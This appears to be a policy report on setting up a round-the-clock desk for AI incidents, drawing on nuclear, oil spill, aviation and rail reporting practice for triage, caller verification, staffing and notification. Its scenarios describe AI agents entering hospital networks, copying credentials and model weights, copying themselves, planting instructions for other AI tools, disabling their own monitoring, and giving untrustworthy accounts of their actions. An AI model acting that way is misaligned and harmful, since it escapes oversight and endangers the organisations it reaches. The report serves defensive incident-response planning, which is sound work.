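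Writing is better for anything that must be exact. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates air, sea and rail accidents, takes reports both by telephone and in writing. People in the industry must report the more serious events to a 24-hour telephone line as soon as reasonably practicable, then send a written notification within 72 hours (ATSB, 2025). For routine incidents, the written notification is enough.

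An AI desk would need the written part much sooner. To search its systems for traces of an agent, a company needs network addresses, account names and the long strings of characters that identify files, which are hard to dictate reliably over the telephone at night. The developer should telephone first and send these details within the hour, quoting the event number. Telephoning is also safer than email, because an agent that has got into a company's network may be able to read or alter its email.

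### How first figures go wrong

On the morning of 7 November 2007, in thick fog, the container ship Cosco Busan struck a tower of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. The collision tore a 212-foot gash in the hull and opened two fuel tanks, one of which held too little oil to leak. The NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009) traces what happened to the estimates of the spill.

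The first estimate came from the pilot who had relieved the one on duty during the collision. At about 9:17 he phoned a spill-response company, said that the leak had stopped, and guessed that it "could be 10 barrels", or about 400 gallons, adding that he did not know. At 9:45 the Coast Guard still described the figure as unverified in a message to its headquarters. At 9:53 a Coast Guard officer phoned a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which advises on spills. The scientist wrote only "10 bbls" in his notes, which he revisited in NOAA's *The Initial Call*. At 10:28 a state official emailed California's emergency warning centre that the ship appeared to have released 10 barrels. The warning centre was still using the figure that afternoon.

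The second estimate was lower still. Two Coast Guard petty officers went aboard, looked at the ship's oil records and interviewed its chief engineer. Shortly after 10:30 they reported a loss of about 146 gallons. They warned that the gauges were imprecise, that they had not been able to measure every tank, and that they had trouble understanding the engineer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coast Guard report faults oil spill response*, they had resorted to drawing pictures and making hand signs. They suggested making another estimate from the two-mile trail of thick oil they had seen. At noon the Coast Guard commander in charge gave the press the 146-gallon figure.

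A state specialist in measuring ships' tanks got aboard at about 12:30, after waiting hours for a boat. He had no difficulty talking to the same engineer in technical English. By 1:35 he had worked out a loss of 58,020 gallons, which he revised the next day to 53,500, more than 360 times the figure given to the press. He waited to report the loss in person because he feared a leak to the newspapers and wanted to explain his method to his superior. He had to wait for a boat again, so the joint command heard the number at about 5 p.m. and the city of San Francisco at about 9 p.m. In between, an official emailed the state warning centre a different wrong figure, 1,840 barrels, or about 77,000 gallons, and investigators never found out where it came from.

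The low estimates did little harm to the cleanup. California required the response companies to prepare for the loss of the ship's largest fuel tank, about 247,000 gallons, unless they had a firm estimate. They sent everything they had nearby, and the NTSB concluded that the bad estimates had not affected the recovery of oil. The public and the city fared worse. A San Francisco emergency manager told investigators that the city would have responded differently if it had known the size of the ship and the hole, regardless of the exact number of gallons spilled, though he could not be sure because it was the city's first oil spill.

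The NTSB criticised the commander for failing to question the estimate. Such a precise number should have made him suspicious, given the slick and the damage to the ship. His staff also had the petty officers' figures for how much oil the damaged tanks held, but nobody gave them to him and he did not ask.

Underestimates are common in smaller spills too. *Chronic, Anthropogenic Hydrocarbon Discharges in the Gulf of Mexico* compared reports made to the Response Center between 2001 and 2012 with satellite radar images taken on or near the same dates. Of the 177 reports that could be checked, 67 matched slicks visible in the images. Samira Daneshgar Asl, who analysed the images, found that the slicks typically covered about 13 times the area the callers had estimated, according to Scientific American's *Minor Oil Spills Are Often Bigger Than Reported*. Oil spreads, so some slicks may have grown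 between the call and the satellite's pass. The slicks visible on radar may also have been the larger ones. A watch officer can therefore reasonably assume that a caller's figure for a spill from his own rig is low, but shouldn't multiply every estimate by 13.

Early estimates can also be too high. When a pipeline leaked off Orange County, California, in 2021, officials first warned of up to 126,000 gallons, then raised the figure to 144,000. Days later the Coast Guard put the loss at between about 24,700 and 131,000 gallons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill off Orange County coast is smaller than estimated* (2021). The upper figure was a planning scenario based on the volume of oil in the pipe.

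The officials in Orange County were right to plan for the loss of everything in the pipe, but they could have avoided most of the confusion by saying from the start that their number was a maximum. A desk should ask for two figures, one for what the caller thinks has happened and one for the most that could have happened. After the Cosco Busan spill, the Coast Guard told its commanders to base their first actions on the entire contents of the damaged tanks. Responders can use the larger figure to decide what to send, and officials can give the public both.

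As at Three Mile Island, each figure also needs its source stated when the officer passes it on. By the time "10 barrels" reached the scientist's notebook, nothing showed that it was a guess by a pilot who had just come aboard. If a figure conflicts with something else the caller has described, the officer should say so. The officer should also relay a better figure as soon as there is one, even if the person who produced it would rather explain it face to face.

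In an AI incident, the equivalent of the full tank is everything the agent could have reached with its access. A developer may know within minutes that the agent had an administrator's password to a customer's network, but need weeks to find out which files it opened.

### Many reports, few investigations

Aviation investigators receive far more reports than they can look into. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had 783 notifications in 2025, according to AAIB (2026), and opened investigations at four levels:

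| Type of investigation | Number in 2025 | Share of notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1 | 0.1% |
| Field | 23 | 3% |
| Correspondence | 56 | 7% |
| Record only | 131 | 17% |

The remaining 73% led to no British investigation, although the branch also supported 45 overseas inquiries. Investigators carry out the field cases themselves. For correspondence cases they rely mostly on a form that the aircraft's commander fills in (AAIB, 2025), and for record-only cases mostly on what the commander said when reporting. The AAIB warns that it cannot vouch for the accuracy of that information.

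Australia's totals are larger because its bureau also collects routine incidents. It received 14,609 aviation notifications in the year to June 2025 and reduced these to 4,433 occurrences, since several people may report one event and some reports do not meet the legal definition. ATSB's *Influencing safer transport* gives a higher count of 7,636 occurrences processed in calendar 2025, which may include a backlog. On either figure, the bureau receives two or three notifications per event, so an event number helps with merging reports as well as following them.

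The ATSB published 67 final investigation reports that year for air, sea and rail together. Even if all had concerned aviation, they would amount to about 1.5% of the aviation occurrences. The bureau investigates events that suggest a continuing weakness in an organisation or system. A serious event without such signs may get a short investigation or a factual summary. For an event that only offers a useful lesson, the bureau publishes a brief summary of facts from the notification and any follow-up enquiries. The remaining reports go into a database, where researchers can look for patterns.

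When resources are short, the bureau puts passenger flights ahead of cargo and private flying, and small drones last. It also considers whether the police, a regulator or the company will investigate credibly without it, how promptly the notification arrived, and whether the case would be good training for its staff.

The UK's rail investigators carry out a preliminary examination of some incidents before deciding how to respond. They received 488 notifications in 2025 and chose 54 for this step, according to Railway-News' *RAIB publishes 2025 annual report*. A similar brief examination would suit AI incidents, because a developer's first account may not make clear whether the event was trivial.

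These proportions are to be expected when people are told to report if in doubt. If the desk followed up most of what it received, callers would probably be holding back uncertain cases. Legislators who fund an AI desk should know this in advance, because a desk that opens 30 investigations from 1,000 calls will look idle to anyone who expected 1,000 responses. But officers who file hundreds of harmless reports may stop listening carefully to the next one.

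Aviation triage is only a partial model for an AI desk because investigators choose the events they will learn most from, whereas an AI desk first has to decide who needs to be alerted immediately.

### Ten questions for an AI desk

The following draft combines the older lists, in roughly the order in which a watch officer would need the answers:

1. Who are you, whom do you work for, and on what number can we reach you for the next few hours?
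2. Is the agent still running, or could a copy of it be running somewhere else?
3. Who can stop it, and has that person tried?
4. Which systems outside its operator's control has it touched, and who owns them?
5. Could anyone get hurt, or could an essential service such as a hospital or a water supply fail?
6. Has it taken passwords, access keys, personal data or model weights?
7. What is the most it could have reached with the access it had, and what could make things worse?
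8. When did it start, when did you find out, and how do you know?
9. Has it left anything behind that could still do harm?
10. Whom have you told, and whom are you about to tell?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The eighth question, "how do you know?", matters because the caller may have read the system's logs, received a complaint from outside, or asked the agent what it did. An agent's own account deserves no more trust than the relief pilot's guess until someone has checked it against the logs.

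The ninth question corresponds to asking about dangerous goods in the aircraft wreck. An agent may leave behind a program that runs later, or text containing instructions that could hijack another AI tool. A company that uses its own AI tool to read the affected files could then have a second incident.

A caller from outside the developer will not be able to answer about half of these questions. The hospital's computer manager can say what she sees, which machines the agent is on and whether she can disconnect them, but not who operates it. The officer should record "don't know" as an answer and move on. If the caller has time for only three questions, the officer should ask the second, third and fourth.

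### Three levels of urgency

The tiers earlier in this report set how soon a developer should call. The desk needs a separate rule for how to respond, because a call made within an hour of discovery may concern something that ended a month ago. The draft rule below depends on whether the harm is continuing and who can stop it. An agent's unauthorised presence on somebody else's system counts as continuing harm, even if the agent has not yet damaged anything.

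| Level | When it applies | What the watch officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is continuing, or nobody can rule it out, and no one who can stop it is doing so | Starts telephoning responders while the caller stays on the line |
| 2 | Someone is stopping it but has not confirmed success, or it has stopped and outsiders still need to protect themselves | Telephones the affected organisations within the hour and sets a time to ring the caller back |
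| 3 | Someone has confirmed that it has stopped, and nobody outside needs to act before morning | Issues an event number and leaves the report for the day staff |

If an agent is moving through a hospital's network from a rented server and nobody knows who launched it, the event is level 1. The people who can stop it are the hospital's network staff and the company that rents out the server. If a developer shut its agent down an hour ago, but the agent had already copied passwords from a software company, the event is level 2 until the software company has changed them. If an agent switched off its own monitoring in a sealed test and engineers have since halted it, the event is level 3.

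Stolen weights are harder to classify. A thief may keep running a copy indefinitely and the developer cannot switch it off, which would keep the event at level 1 forever. In the first hours, though, the copy may still be on a server whose owner can lock it, so it is worth waking that owner. Once there are no fresh leads on where the copy is, the matter belongs to the police, and the desk can lower the level.

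Callers rarely know much at first, so a rule that treats the unknown as continuing harm is likely to put too many events at level 1. Some overestimation is acceptable. The companies that sent skimmers to the Cosco Busan prepared for a spill more than four times the real size, and the NTSB judged their response timely and effective. Calling a network engineer costs much less than sending a fleet of skimmers. But engineers woken by several false alarms in a week will be slow to answer the next call, so the officer should keep asking the second and third questions and lower the level once there is good evidence for doing so.

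The officer needs evidence beyond the developer's assurance, since a company in trouble has a strong incentive to believe the problem is under control. The officer should ask who stopped the agent, at what time, and what the logs have recorded since. An officer should be free to raise the level alone, but should need a second person's agreement to lower it from level 1.

The levels do not measure the size of the harm, so if a member of the public reports an agent that is flooding a hobby forum with advertisements, and nobody can stop it, the report is level 1 in the table. The desk first needs to check that the event is the kind it was set up to handle, and to send the forum's owner elsewhere if it isn't.

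### Checking who is calling

Someone will eventually call the desk and lie. A hoaxer may do it for fun, and a competitor or hostile government might invent an incident to get a service shut down. An attacker already inside a company's systems could pose on the phone as its security chief to find out how much the desk knows. The most dangerous false call may be one reporting that a real incident is over, because responders would then stop working on it.

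AI agents add to the problem because they can place calls in convincing human voices, and one has already sent the police a false report. An agent might also call the desk because someone told it to, or because it decided it should report something it found. In either case, its operator may not know about the call.

The best defence against impostors is the old practice of ringing back. The watch officer takes the details, ends the call, and rings the organisation on a number the desk already holds, not one the caller gave, since an impostor would give his own. Developers should register their numbers in advance, with at least two named people and one telephone that does not run through the company's own network, which an AI agent or intruder might control. If a hospital or small firm has never registered, the officer can look up its main switchboard and ask for whoever runs its computers.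 The dedicated line gives nuclear plants some of this protection, since a hoaxer would need access to a plant's telephones to use it.

Calling back takes a few minutes, and at level 1 the officer should use that time to take any steps that would do little harm if the report were false. Telling a hospital that the desk has an unconfirmed report, and asking it to look for a particular account on its network, takes perhaps half an hour of the hospital's time. Advising it to disconnect its patient records could hurt people, so the officer should wait to do so until the desk has confirmed the report or the hospital itself has found the account. The officer should also call back before lowering the level of an event or recording a retraction.

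If an outsider reports a developer's agent, the desk will call the developer, who may deny everything, perhaps sincerely, because it may not yet know what its agent did. The officer should record both accounts and keep the event open until someone has checked the logs. A callback confirms only the caller's identity, and a genuine caller may still be badly wrong, as the Cosco Busan's relief pilot was.

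An AI agent that calls on its own initiative should get the same treatment. The officer writes down what it reports and phones a person at the organisation that operates it or the one it says is in danger. Responders should not act on the agent's word alone. Software can place thousands of calls at once and block the public line, so registered developers and responders need a separate number.

Anonymous callers are harder to handle. An engineer may want to report that her employer is concealing an AI agent's break-in, and the desk could expose her by calling the employer's registered number. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists the anonymity of reporters as one of seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. An urgent desk can offer anonymity to individuals, though not to companies with a duty to report. It could give the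 engineer a password along with the event number, so that she can ring again with more details without giving her name. The event number alone would not show that she was the original caller, because anyone could quote it once the desk had published the event. To check her report without calling her employer, the officer can ring the organisation whose systems she says the agent entered and ask it to examine them.

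## Staffing the desk day and night

Keeping one or two people on duty around the clock requires a much larger staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's centre is the best documented of the three American centres because the commission's internal watchdog investigated a year in which the agency nearly ran out of qualified watch officers.

### Who is on watch

Two people work each shift at the Operations Center. The headquarters operations officer takes reports and decides what to do about them, while a colleague helps with procedures, communications and paperwork. According to the Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Headquarters Operations Center Staffing* (2018), the supporting job is a step toward qualifying for the main one, though a fully qualified officer usually fills it. The NRC designed its response procedures for two qualified people.

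Shifts last 12 hours, and officers work seven days and then take seven off. The schedule repeats every 60 weeks, and each officer spends six of those weeks on ordinary eight-hour office days, training, taking leave or filling gaps on the watch. Because the cycle is longer than a year, the same people do not work the same holidays every year.

The officers are engineers or scientists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 advertisement, *Nuclear Systems Engineer/Scientist (HOO/HERO) Job in Rockville, MD*, requires a degree in engineering or physical science (or equivalent education and experience) and at least a year's relevant experience, including knowledge of how reactors fail and responsibility for emergency communications. Recruits need a security clearance, classroom training and supervised watches before the agency certifies them. Pay ranges from $120,579 to $185,234, and certification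 makes officers eligible for the higher grade. The advertisement does not give the length of the training, but it probably takes months, because trainees the agency chose in late 2017 seem to have still been qualifying the following spring.

The regional offices back up the centre, as their duty officers already did in 1982. Today each region has qualified operations officers who can take over the centre's communications during an exercise or planned maintenance, but the regional centres have no routine night shift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advertised one of these jobs in Arlington, Texas, in September 2026. The successful candidate must pass a qualification board and spend at least 10% of the year taking reports, either in Arlington or at headquarters.

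The Response Center works from Coast Guard headquarters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's training page *National Response Center (NRC)* puts the center's workload at about 30,000 notifications a year. There seems to be no public information on how many officers work a shift, what qualifications they need or how long they train. They probably need less technical knowledge than their nuclear counterparts, because the on-scene coordinator judges how dangerous a spill is. The officer has to ask the right questions and find the right coordinator quickly.

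It is also hard to establish how many people work each NTSB shift. The staffing table in the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) has no line for its 24-hour centre. The division that runs the centre belongs to the managing director's office, which has 34 posts for all its work, including disaster assistance and building management. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take more than a third of those posts, so one watch officer per shift seems likelier, unless the board also uses contractors.

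The NTSB's marine investigators take turns as duty officer, answering accident notifications at any hour and asking for missing details. Its *Aviation Accident Investigator (OPS) Job in Washington, DC* (2025) requires investigators to be available 24 hours a day while assigned to the "Go-Team", the group that travels to major accidents.

### How many people one seat takes

Filling one seat day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time federal employee is paid for 2,080 hours but works about 1,750 after holidays, leave and sickness, so one seat needs five people. That estimate is too low because watch officers also have to train. For its 2017 budget, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed 1,420 productive hours per person after leave, training and travel, which works out to 6.2 people per seat.

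| Seats | Hours a year | People at 1,750 hours | People at 1,420 hours | Yearly cost, generalists | Yearly cost, nuclear grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,760 | 5.0 | 6.2 | $1.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 2 | 17,520 | 10.0 | 12.3 | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| 3 | 26,280 | 15.0 | 18.5 | $3.0 million | $3.9 million |

The cost estimates are based on the larger number of staff. The estimate for generalists uses the midpoint of the salary range in the NTSB's *Support Operations Coordinator Job in Washington, DC* (2026), about $117,800. That is not a watch officer's job, but it is in the part of the board that oversees the centre. The estimate for nuclear grades uses the midpoint of the Operations Center's range, about $152,900. Both estimates add 37% for benefits, the proportion in the NTSB's budget. They leave out supervisors, premises, and extra pay for nights and Sundays, so the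 actual cost would be higher.

By 2017 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cut its budget for watch officers by 1.5 posts to 11, although staffing two seats around the clock took 12.3 on its own assumptions. The cut saved roughly $300,000 a year at 2025 pay. Managers argued that regional officers could fill any gaps, but did not consult the regions. The watch officers learned of the cut only when the agency declined to fill a vacancy.

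Retirements and promotions then reduced the roster by a quarter, and hiring freezes delayed replacements, leaving nine officers for 12 weeks. An officer who works seven 12-hour shifts a fortnight covers a quarter of one seat's shifts, so two seats need eight officers even if nobody is ill. By September, leave and sickness had reduced the number available to seven.

To fill the gaps, officers each worked between 40 and 172 extra hours over the year, and some worked 9 to 11 shifts in a fortnight. Regional officers covered 73 shifts, about 5% of the total, mostly at short notice. When that was not enough, the agency put people without the qualification in the second seat for 14 shifts over ten weeks, about one shift in ten in that period. These people could not carry out some of the procedures and were there mainly so that the qualified officer would not be alone.

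No serious emergency happened on those shifts, and some staff told the inspector general's investigators they were relieved. The investigators could not show that errors had increased, but thought fatigue might explain some of those that occurred. The damage to training is clearer, since watch officers' professional development fell from more than 670 hours in the first half of the year to 28 in the second. A new centre is likely to make the same mistake, because a budget office that sees two people on duty and 12 on the roster will think the other ten are spare.

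### When call volume sets the number

The Response Center receives 30,000 notifications a year, or 3.4 an hour. One officer could handle that average rate, but calls do not arrive evenly. Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to estimate how many callers will find everyone busy. It assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate and that callers wait instead of hanging up.

The formula starts with the workload, *a*, which is calls per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. If a call takes 15 minutes, which is an assumption, *a* is 3.42 × 0.25, or about 0.86. For two seats, the chance that a caller has to wait is:

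B ÷ (1 + a + B), where B = (a² ÷ 2) × 2 ÷ (2 − a)

With two officers on duty, about 26% of callers would have to wait, for an average of 13 minutes. A third officer would reduce that share to 6% and the average wait for those callers to seven minutes.

The result depends heavily on both inputs. The EPA's *Notification of Episodic Releases of Oil and Hazardous Substances* counts an average of 21,789 oil and chemical notifications a year from 2021 to 2023, and HSToday, a news site on homeland security, gives 25,760 reports of all kinds for 2019. Six facilities told the EPA that a call took them between 5 and 20 minutes, which makes 15 reasonable. But the officer still has to write up the report and alert a coordinator after the caller hangs up. If that takes another 15 minutes and nobody else does it, the picture changes a good deal:

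| Reports a year | Minutes of work per report | Callers who wait, 2 seats | 3 seats | 4 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,789 | 15 | 15% | 3% | under 1% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 26% | 6% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 79% | 32% | 11% |

The Response Center therefore probably needs three or four officers at a time, and more in the daytime or during a hurricane, when calls come in faster than the yearly average. The formula doesn't show how many officers the center actually has.

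The same calculation doesn't help much for the NTSB. The board opens or supports more than 1,300 domestic and about 450 foreign investigations a year, or about one every five hours. It must receive more calls than that, but probably not enough to keep two people busy.

An AI desk would be quieter still. If it received 300 reports a year, or one every 29 hours, and a single officer spent half an hour on each, fewer than 2% of callers would find the line busy. About two in three 12-hour shifts would pass without a call. The team's size would therefore depend on the need for a second person in an emergency and on keeping the first one alert.

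Staffing for the average number of calls would also leave the desk short on its worst night. An agent that enters forty companies could produce forty calls within an hour, which is ten officers' work at 15 minutes each. Staffing permanently for such a night would cost more than $9 million a year, so the desk needs a list of off-duty staff to call in and a recorded message telling callers who should stay on the line.

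### What goes wrong at a quiet desk

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a blank clock face and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch. Later experiments found similar declines in performance on other monotonous tasks with few signals.

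A ringing telephone is harder to miss than the jumping pointer in Mackworth's experiment, so officers at a notification centre will usually pick up. But they may think slowly, skip a question, or accept the caller's first explanation because it lets them finish sooner. The desk's other work, such as watching an inbox, a web form or the news for signs of trouble, is closer to the task Mackworth studied.

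Alertness is lowest in the early hours, roughly when the accident at Three Mile Island began. In 2003 the psychologists Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker pooled studies of workplace accidents and injuries and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. The risk also rose over successive nights and was about a third higher on the fourth than on the first. Most of the studies covered industrial work, so the figures may not apply to answering telephones, but they are still a reason not to schedule seven 12-hour nights in a row.

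Night staff can fall asleep even when they know how much depends on them. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. In March 2011 two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, without reaching anyone in the control tower. The only controller on duty, who was working his fourth night shift in a row, had fallen asleep. The FAA added a second controller to that shift, and within weeks did the same at more than two dozen other facilities where people worked alone at night.

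Lack of practice is a problem that takes longer to appear. If one call in ten to an AI desk were urgent, about five urgent calls a year would come in during each officer's watches. A trainee who spent 12 weeks on the desk would hear about 17 calls of any kind, which is too few to learn from. An officer could go a year without having to wake a network engineer at night.

### Keeping officers awake and in practice

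The cheapest remedy is to give the officer other work. The Operations Center's officers also process allegations about safety at licensed sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's undated job advertisement, *Continuity Watch Officer*, describes a broader role that combines assessing event reports with testing communications equipment, designing exercises and helping to keep the agency running when its offices close. The job requires no degree. These tasks suit a quiet night because the officer can drop them at once. Work with deadlines is a poor fit, since an officer with a report due at six will be tempted to rush callers.

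Drills help with the lack of practice. A supervisor can ring the desk at an unannounced hour with an invented incident, include some wrong details, and check whether the officer asks for the source of the details. One drill per officer per month would give each officer more practice than real urgent calls do. The agency would have to label drills clearly in every message it sends outside, or a responder could act on one. Drills do little for boredom, because they last half an hour.

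Sharing a desk with a busier hazard deals with both problems. An officer who takes oil spill reports for part of the night stays awake, gets used to frightened and confused callers, and has colleagues in the room. The Response Center already covers several hazards, and according to the EPA one call there satisfies the reporting rules of several programmes. But an AI call may come during a hurricane, when nobody has time for it, and officers who take 80 spill reports a day may treat an unfamiliar AI report as another small spill. The AI desk should therefore keep one officer whose first duty is AI calls and who helps with other calls when free.

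Replacing a staffed seat with an on-call rota saves the most money. Assuming the government paid a tenth of normal hourly pay for time on call, keeping one person on call at nuclear pay grades would cost about $64,000 a year, compared with $1.3 million for a staffed seat. That would be good enough for calls that can wait an hour. But a person woken from deep sleep can take a quarter of an hour or more to think clearly, and may not be home to answer, as happened at Three Mile Island. An AI desk has to start phoning responders while the caller is still on the line, so the call should go to someone who is already awake, and the rota should supply the experts.

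### A team for the AI desk

A workable arrangement is to keep one AI watch officer on duty at all times in a host centre that already works round the clock, with a second officer from that centre trained to help. At level 1, the AI officer questions the caller while the second officer telephones responders. The second officer can also cover meal breaks and agree to lower an event's level, but must not be the only person answering the host centre's own telephones.

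The AI watch officers would be generalists, because people who understand how AI models behave are scarce and expensive, and few of them would stay in a job with one call every 29 hours. A developer's assurances could easily mislead a generalist, which is a reason to hire technical staff, as the nuclear agency does. But it is more realistic to hire people who can question a caller well, and teach them enough about passwords, logs and agents to follow the answers. Officers should be able to reach an expert within minutes.

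| Duty specialist | Returns the officer's call within | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | 10 minutes | Could the agent have copied itself or left instructions for another AI tool? |
| Cybersecurity | 10 minutes | Which accounts should the affected company lock first? |
| Biology | 30 minutes | Could someone use what the model described to make something dangerous? |
| Law | 60 minutes | May the desk give one company's name to another? |

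Model behaviour and cybersecurity specialists come first because a running agent can do more damage in an hour. Someone who receives a dangerous answer about biology usually needs days or weeks to use it, so a response within half an hour is enough unless the caller believes someone already has the material. Lawyers come last because the desk should have written permission in advance to warn anyone in immediate danger, so an officer never has to wait for legal advice before making a level 1 call. If a specialist doesn't answer the first call, the officer should ring the deputy straight away.

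Each field would need at least five people taking week-long turns alongside day jobs elsewhere, so about 20 in all. Some will have worked for an AI company or hold shares in one, so the officer needs to see these interests listed beside each name and choose someone else if that company is involved. Industry experts could supplement this rota but should not be the only source of advice on their own products.

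The desk would need 6.2 watch officers, rounded up to seven, at about $1.1 million a year. Paying four specialists to be on call, again assuming a tenth of normal pay, would add about $260,000, for a total of about $1.4 million before supervision, night pay and premises. Staffing the four specialist roles around the clock instead would cost more than $5 million.

Rosters should also allow for security clearances. In 2018, two of the new recruits at the Operations Center could not share a shift, even when fully qualified, because neither was cleared to be in the room without a more highly cleared colleague. A desk that hires all its staff at once would have this problem on every shift.

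### What software can do at the desk

AI tools could take over much of the clerical work. They could transcribe each call as it happens, translate for callers who speak another language, and show the officer which of the ten questions are still unanswered. They could also search for earlier reports about the same agent, which would help most on a night with forty calls, and draft the message to responders for the officer to correct and send. All of this saves time, and the officer can catch mistakes before they reach anyone outside if there is a recording to check against.

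Software tools should not send a message, lower an event's level or close a case on their own. Officers who receive a fluent summary may stop listening to the caller, and a summary can easily turn "could be 10 barrels" into "10 barrels". Officers should therefore enter the urgent facts by hand, including who measured them and how, before reading the software's summary.

There are further reasons to have a person take calls about AI hazards. An AI tool at the desk may run on the same model as the agent being reported, and so could share its faults or be misled by the same planted text. If the developer shut that model down to contain the incident, the desk would lose its tool while calls were coming in. If the tool runs on the developer's own servers, the developer might be able to read what an outsider, or one of its own engineers, reports about it. An officer with a telephone, a printed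 list of numbers and a paper form avoids these problems.

Callers may also need persuading to act on advice. A hospital's computer manager may hesitate to disconnect a machine on the advice of a synthetic voice, particularly when she is calling about an AI system. If a person answers, she can ask how sure he is and what he would do in her position.

The desk's AI tools should run on computers that cannot reach its telephone system or contact list. Where possible, they should use a model from a different developer than the model being reported. Officers will not always know at first which model a report concerns, so they must be able to switch the tools off during a call. They should work one shift a month entirely on paper so that they can still do the job without the tools.

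## Reaching the people who can act

A report does little good until it reaches somebody who can limit the harm. A nuclear plant warns local authorities itself and leaves the Operations Center to tell the rest of the government. The Response Center telephones an official the government has already assigned to the area. Air traffic controllers speak on a conference line that stays open day and night.

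### Warning the neighbours first

A nuclear plant must be able to warn state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. It then calls the Operations Center, which it must do within an hour. State and local officials come first because they can sound the sirens, close roads and tell people to stay indoors or leave, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would mostly advise them. A direct call also means the plant's figures pass through fewer people before reaching the state.

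The deadline is realistic because the shift normally just fills in a standard form giving the emergency class, whether radioactive material is escaping, the wind direction and any advice for the public. The call goes to county dispatchers and state warning points that already work through the night, and federal rules require the plant to test these links every month.

At 2:09 a.m. on 23 February 2026, the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey lost outside power while running at full capacity. The reactor tripped and the diesel generators started as they should. At 2:29 the shift declared an unusual event, the mildest class of emergency. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026* (2026), the plant telephoned the agency's Operations Center at 3:02 and reported that it had already made all its calls to outside authorities.

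The watch officer alerted five of the agency's own people, including the duty officer for the region and managers responsible for reactors and security. The officer also alerted seven desks elsewhere in the federal government:

- the senior watch officer of the Department of Homeland Security;
- the operations centre of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA);
- FEMA's separate national watch centre;
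- the central watch officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- the watch desk of the office that counters weapons of mass destruction;
- two more Homeland Security desks, one of them for the nuclear sector, both by email.

None of these desks could restore Hope Creek's power, but they needed to know so that federal help would be ready if the plant got worse. The list appears to be fixed, so the officer doesn't have to work out whom to call. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for January 28, 2026* (2026) records that the officer alerted the same seven desks a month earlier, when the Comanche Peak plant in Texas declared an unusual event over a security threat. The plant told the state and local authorities first, then called the officer 23 minutes after its declaration. The emergency ended after 77 minutes, and the officer then notified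 all seven desks again so that nobody kept preparing for it.

The officer notifies fewer people about less serious events. On the day of Hope Creek's emergency, a supervisor at the Fermi plant in Michigan failed a fitness-for-duty test, which screens for drugs and alcohol. The officer passed that report only to the regional duty officer.

An AI developer that finds its agent inside a hospital's network should also warn the hospital before it calls the desk. This will often be harder than it is for a nuclear plant, because a plant's neighbours stay the same for decades, while an agent can reach any organisation with an internet connection. The developer may have no number for the hospital, and the hospital may not believe a stranger who rings at night to say that an AI agent is reading its records. If the developer can't reach anyone with authority there within about five minutes, it should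 call the desk and let the watch officer take over. The officer should ring the hospital in any case, since the developer may have understated the incident.

### A coordinator for every place

Callers to the Response Center don't need to know whom to warn. Under 40 CFR 300.125 (reprinted by J. J. Keller, 2025), its staff must immediately relay every notice by telephone to the on-scene coordinator for the place where the spill happened. The EPA generally supplies the coordinators inland and the Coast Guard on the coast, so an officer who knows the location also knows whom to call. The coordinator can direct the cleanup and commit federal money to it, so this one call is more useful than several calls to people who would have to ask permission.

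Other federal bodies receive the report if they have a written agreement with the Response Center. The officer also has to judge whether the event could become a major disaster and, if so, advise FEMA immediately. According to the National Response Center, federal, state and tribal agencies with powers over environmental, railroad or maritime security incidents can apply for real-time notices. With around 80 reports a day nationally, subscribers need to filter these notices by place and type of incident. Otherwise a state water agency would have to search through reports from across the country to find a spill upstream of its own intakes.

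Officers telephone the official who has to act and send notices to agencies that may want to act. An AI incident desk should make the same distinction. If its officers send every report to a long list, everyone, including the officers, can easily assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

It is better to assign coordinators for AI incidents by the kind of organisation affected than by geography, because an agent on a server in Virginia can enter a clinic in Oregon through a supplier in Ireland. The US government already gives each critical sector a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals and the EPA for water. Each agency could name a duty coordinator, and CISA could take the organisations that fit none of these sectors. These coordinators would have less authority than an on-scene coordinator, because most of them couldn't order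 a private company to disconnect anything. The officer would still have to ring the affected organisation, and the coordinator's main job would be to warn similar ones.

### A line that never closes

Aircraft operators report accidents to the NTSB, whose investigators want to preserve evidence. Controllers dealing with an aircraft still in the air need a faster link to people who can intervene. On 11 September 2001, reports of hijackings passed slowly up through the FAA. The military had nine minutes' warning of the first crash, and only because controllers in Boston bypassed the prescribed chain and rang an air defence post directly. It had no warning of the other three crashes.

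The FAA now runs the Domestic Events Network, a recorded 24-hour conference call. *Section 4. Supplemental Duties*, from the FAA's orders to its staff, requires all long-distance traffic control centres and every air traffic facility in the Washington area to take part. Control towers elsewhere must join while the president is landing or taking off. A facility with no permanent connection can ring a toll-free number to speak on the line, and other government agencies listen in.

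A controller who loses contact with an airliner can say so once, and everyone who may need to respond hears it at the same moment. Because nobody has to relay the message, it is less likely to change, and anyone who knows better can correct it immediately. The FAA describes the network's premise as a "need to share" instead of a need to know, but the line does not carry classified information, and nobody may give the president's exact location over it.

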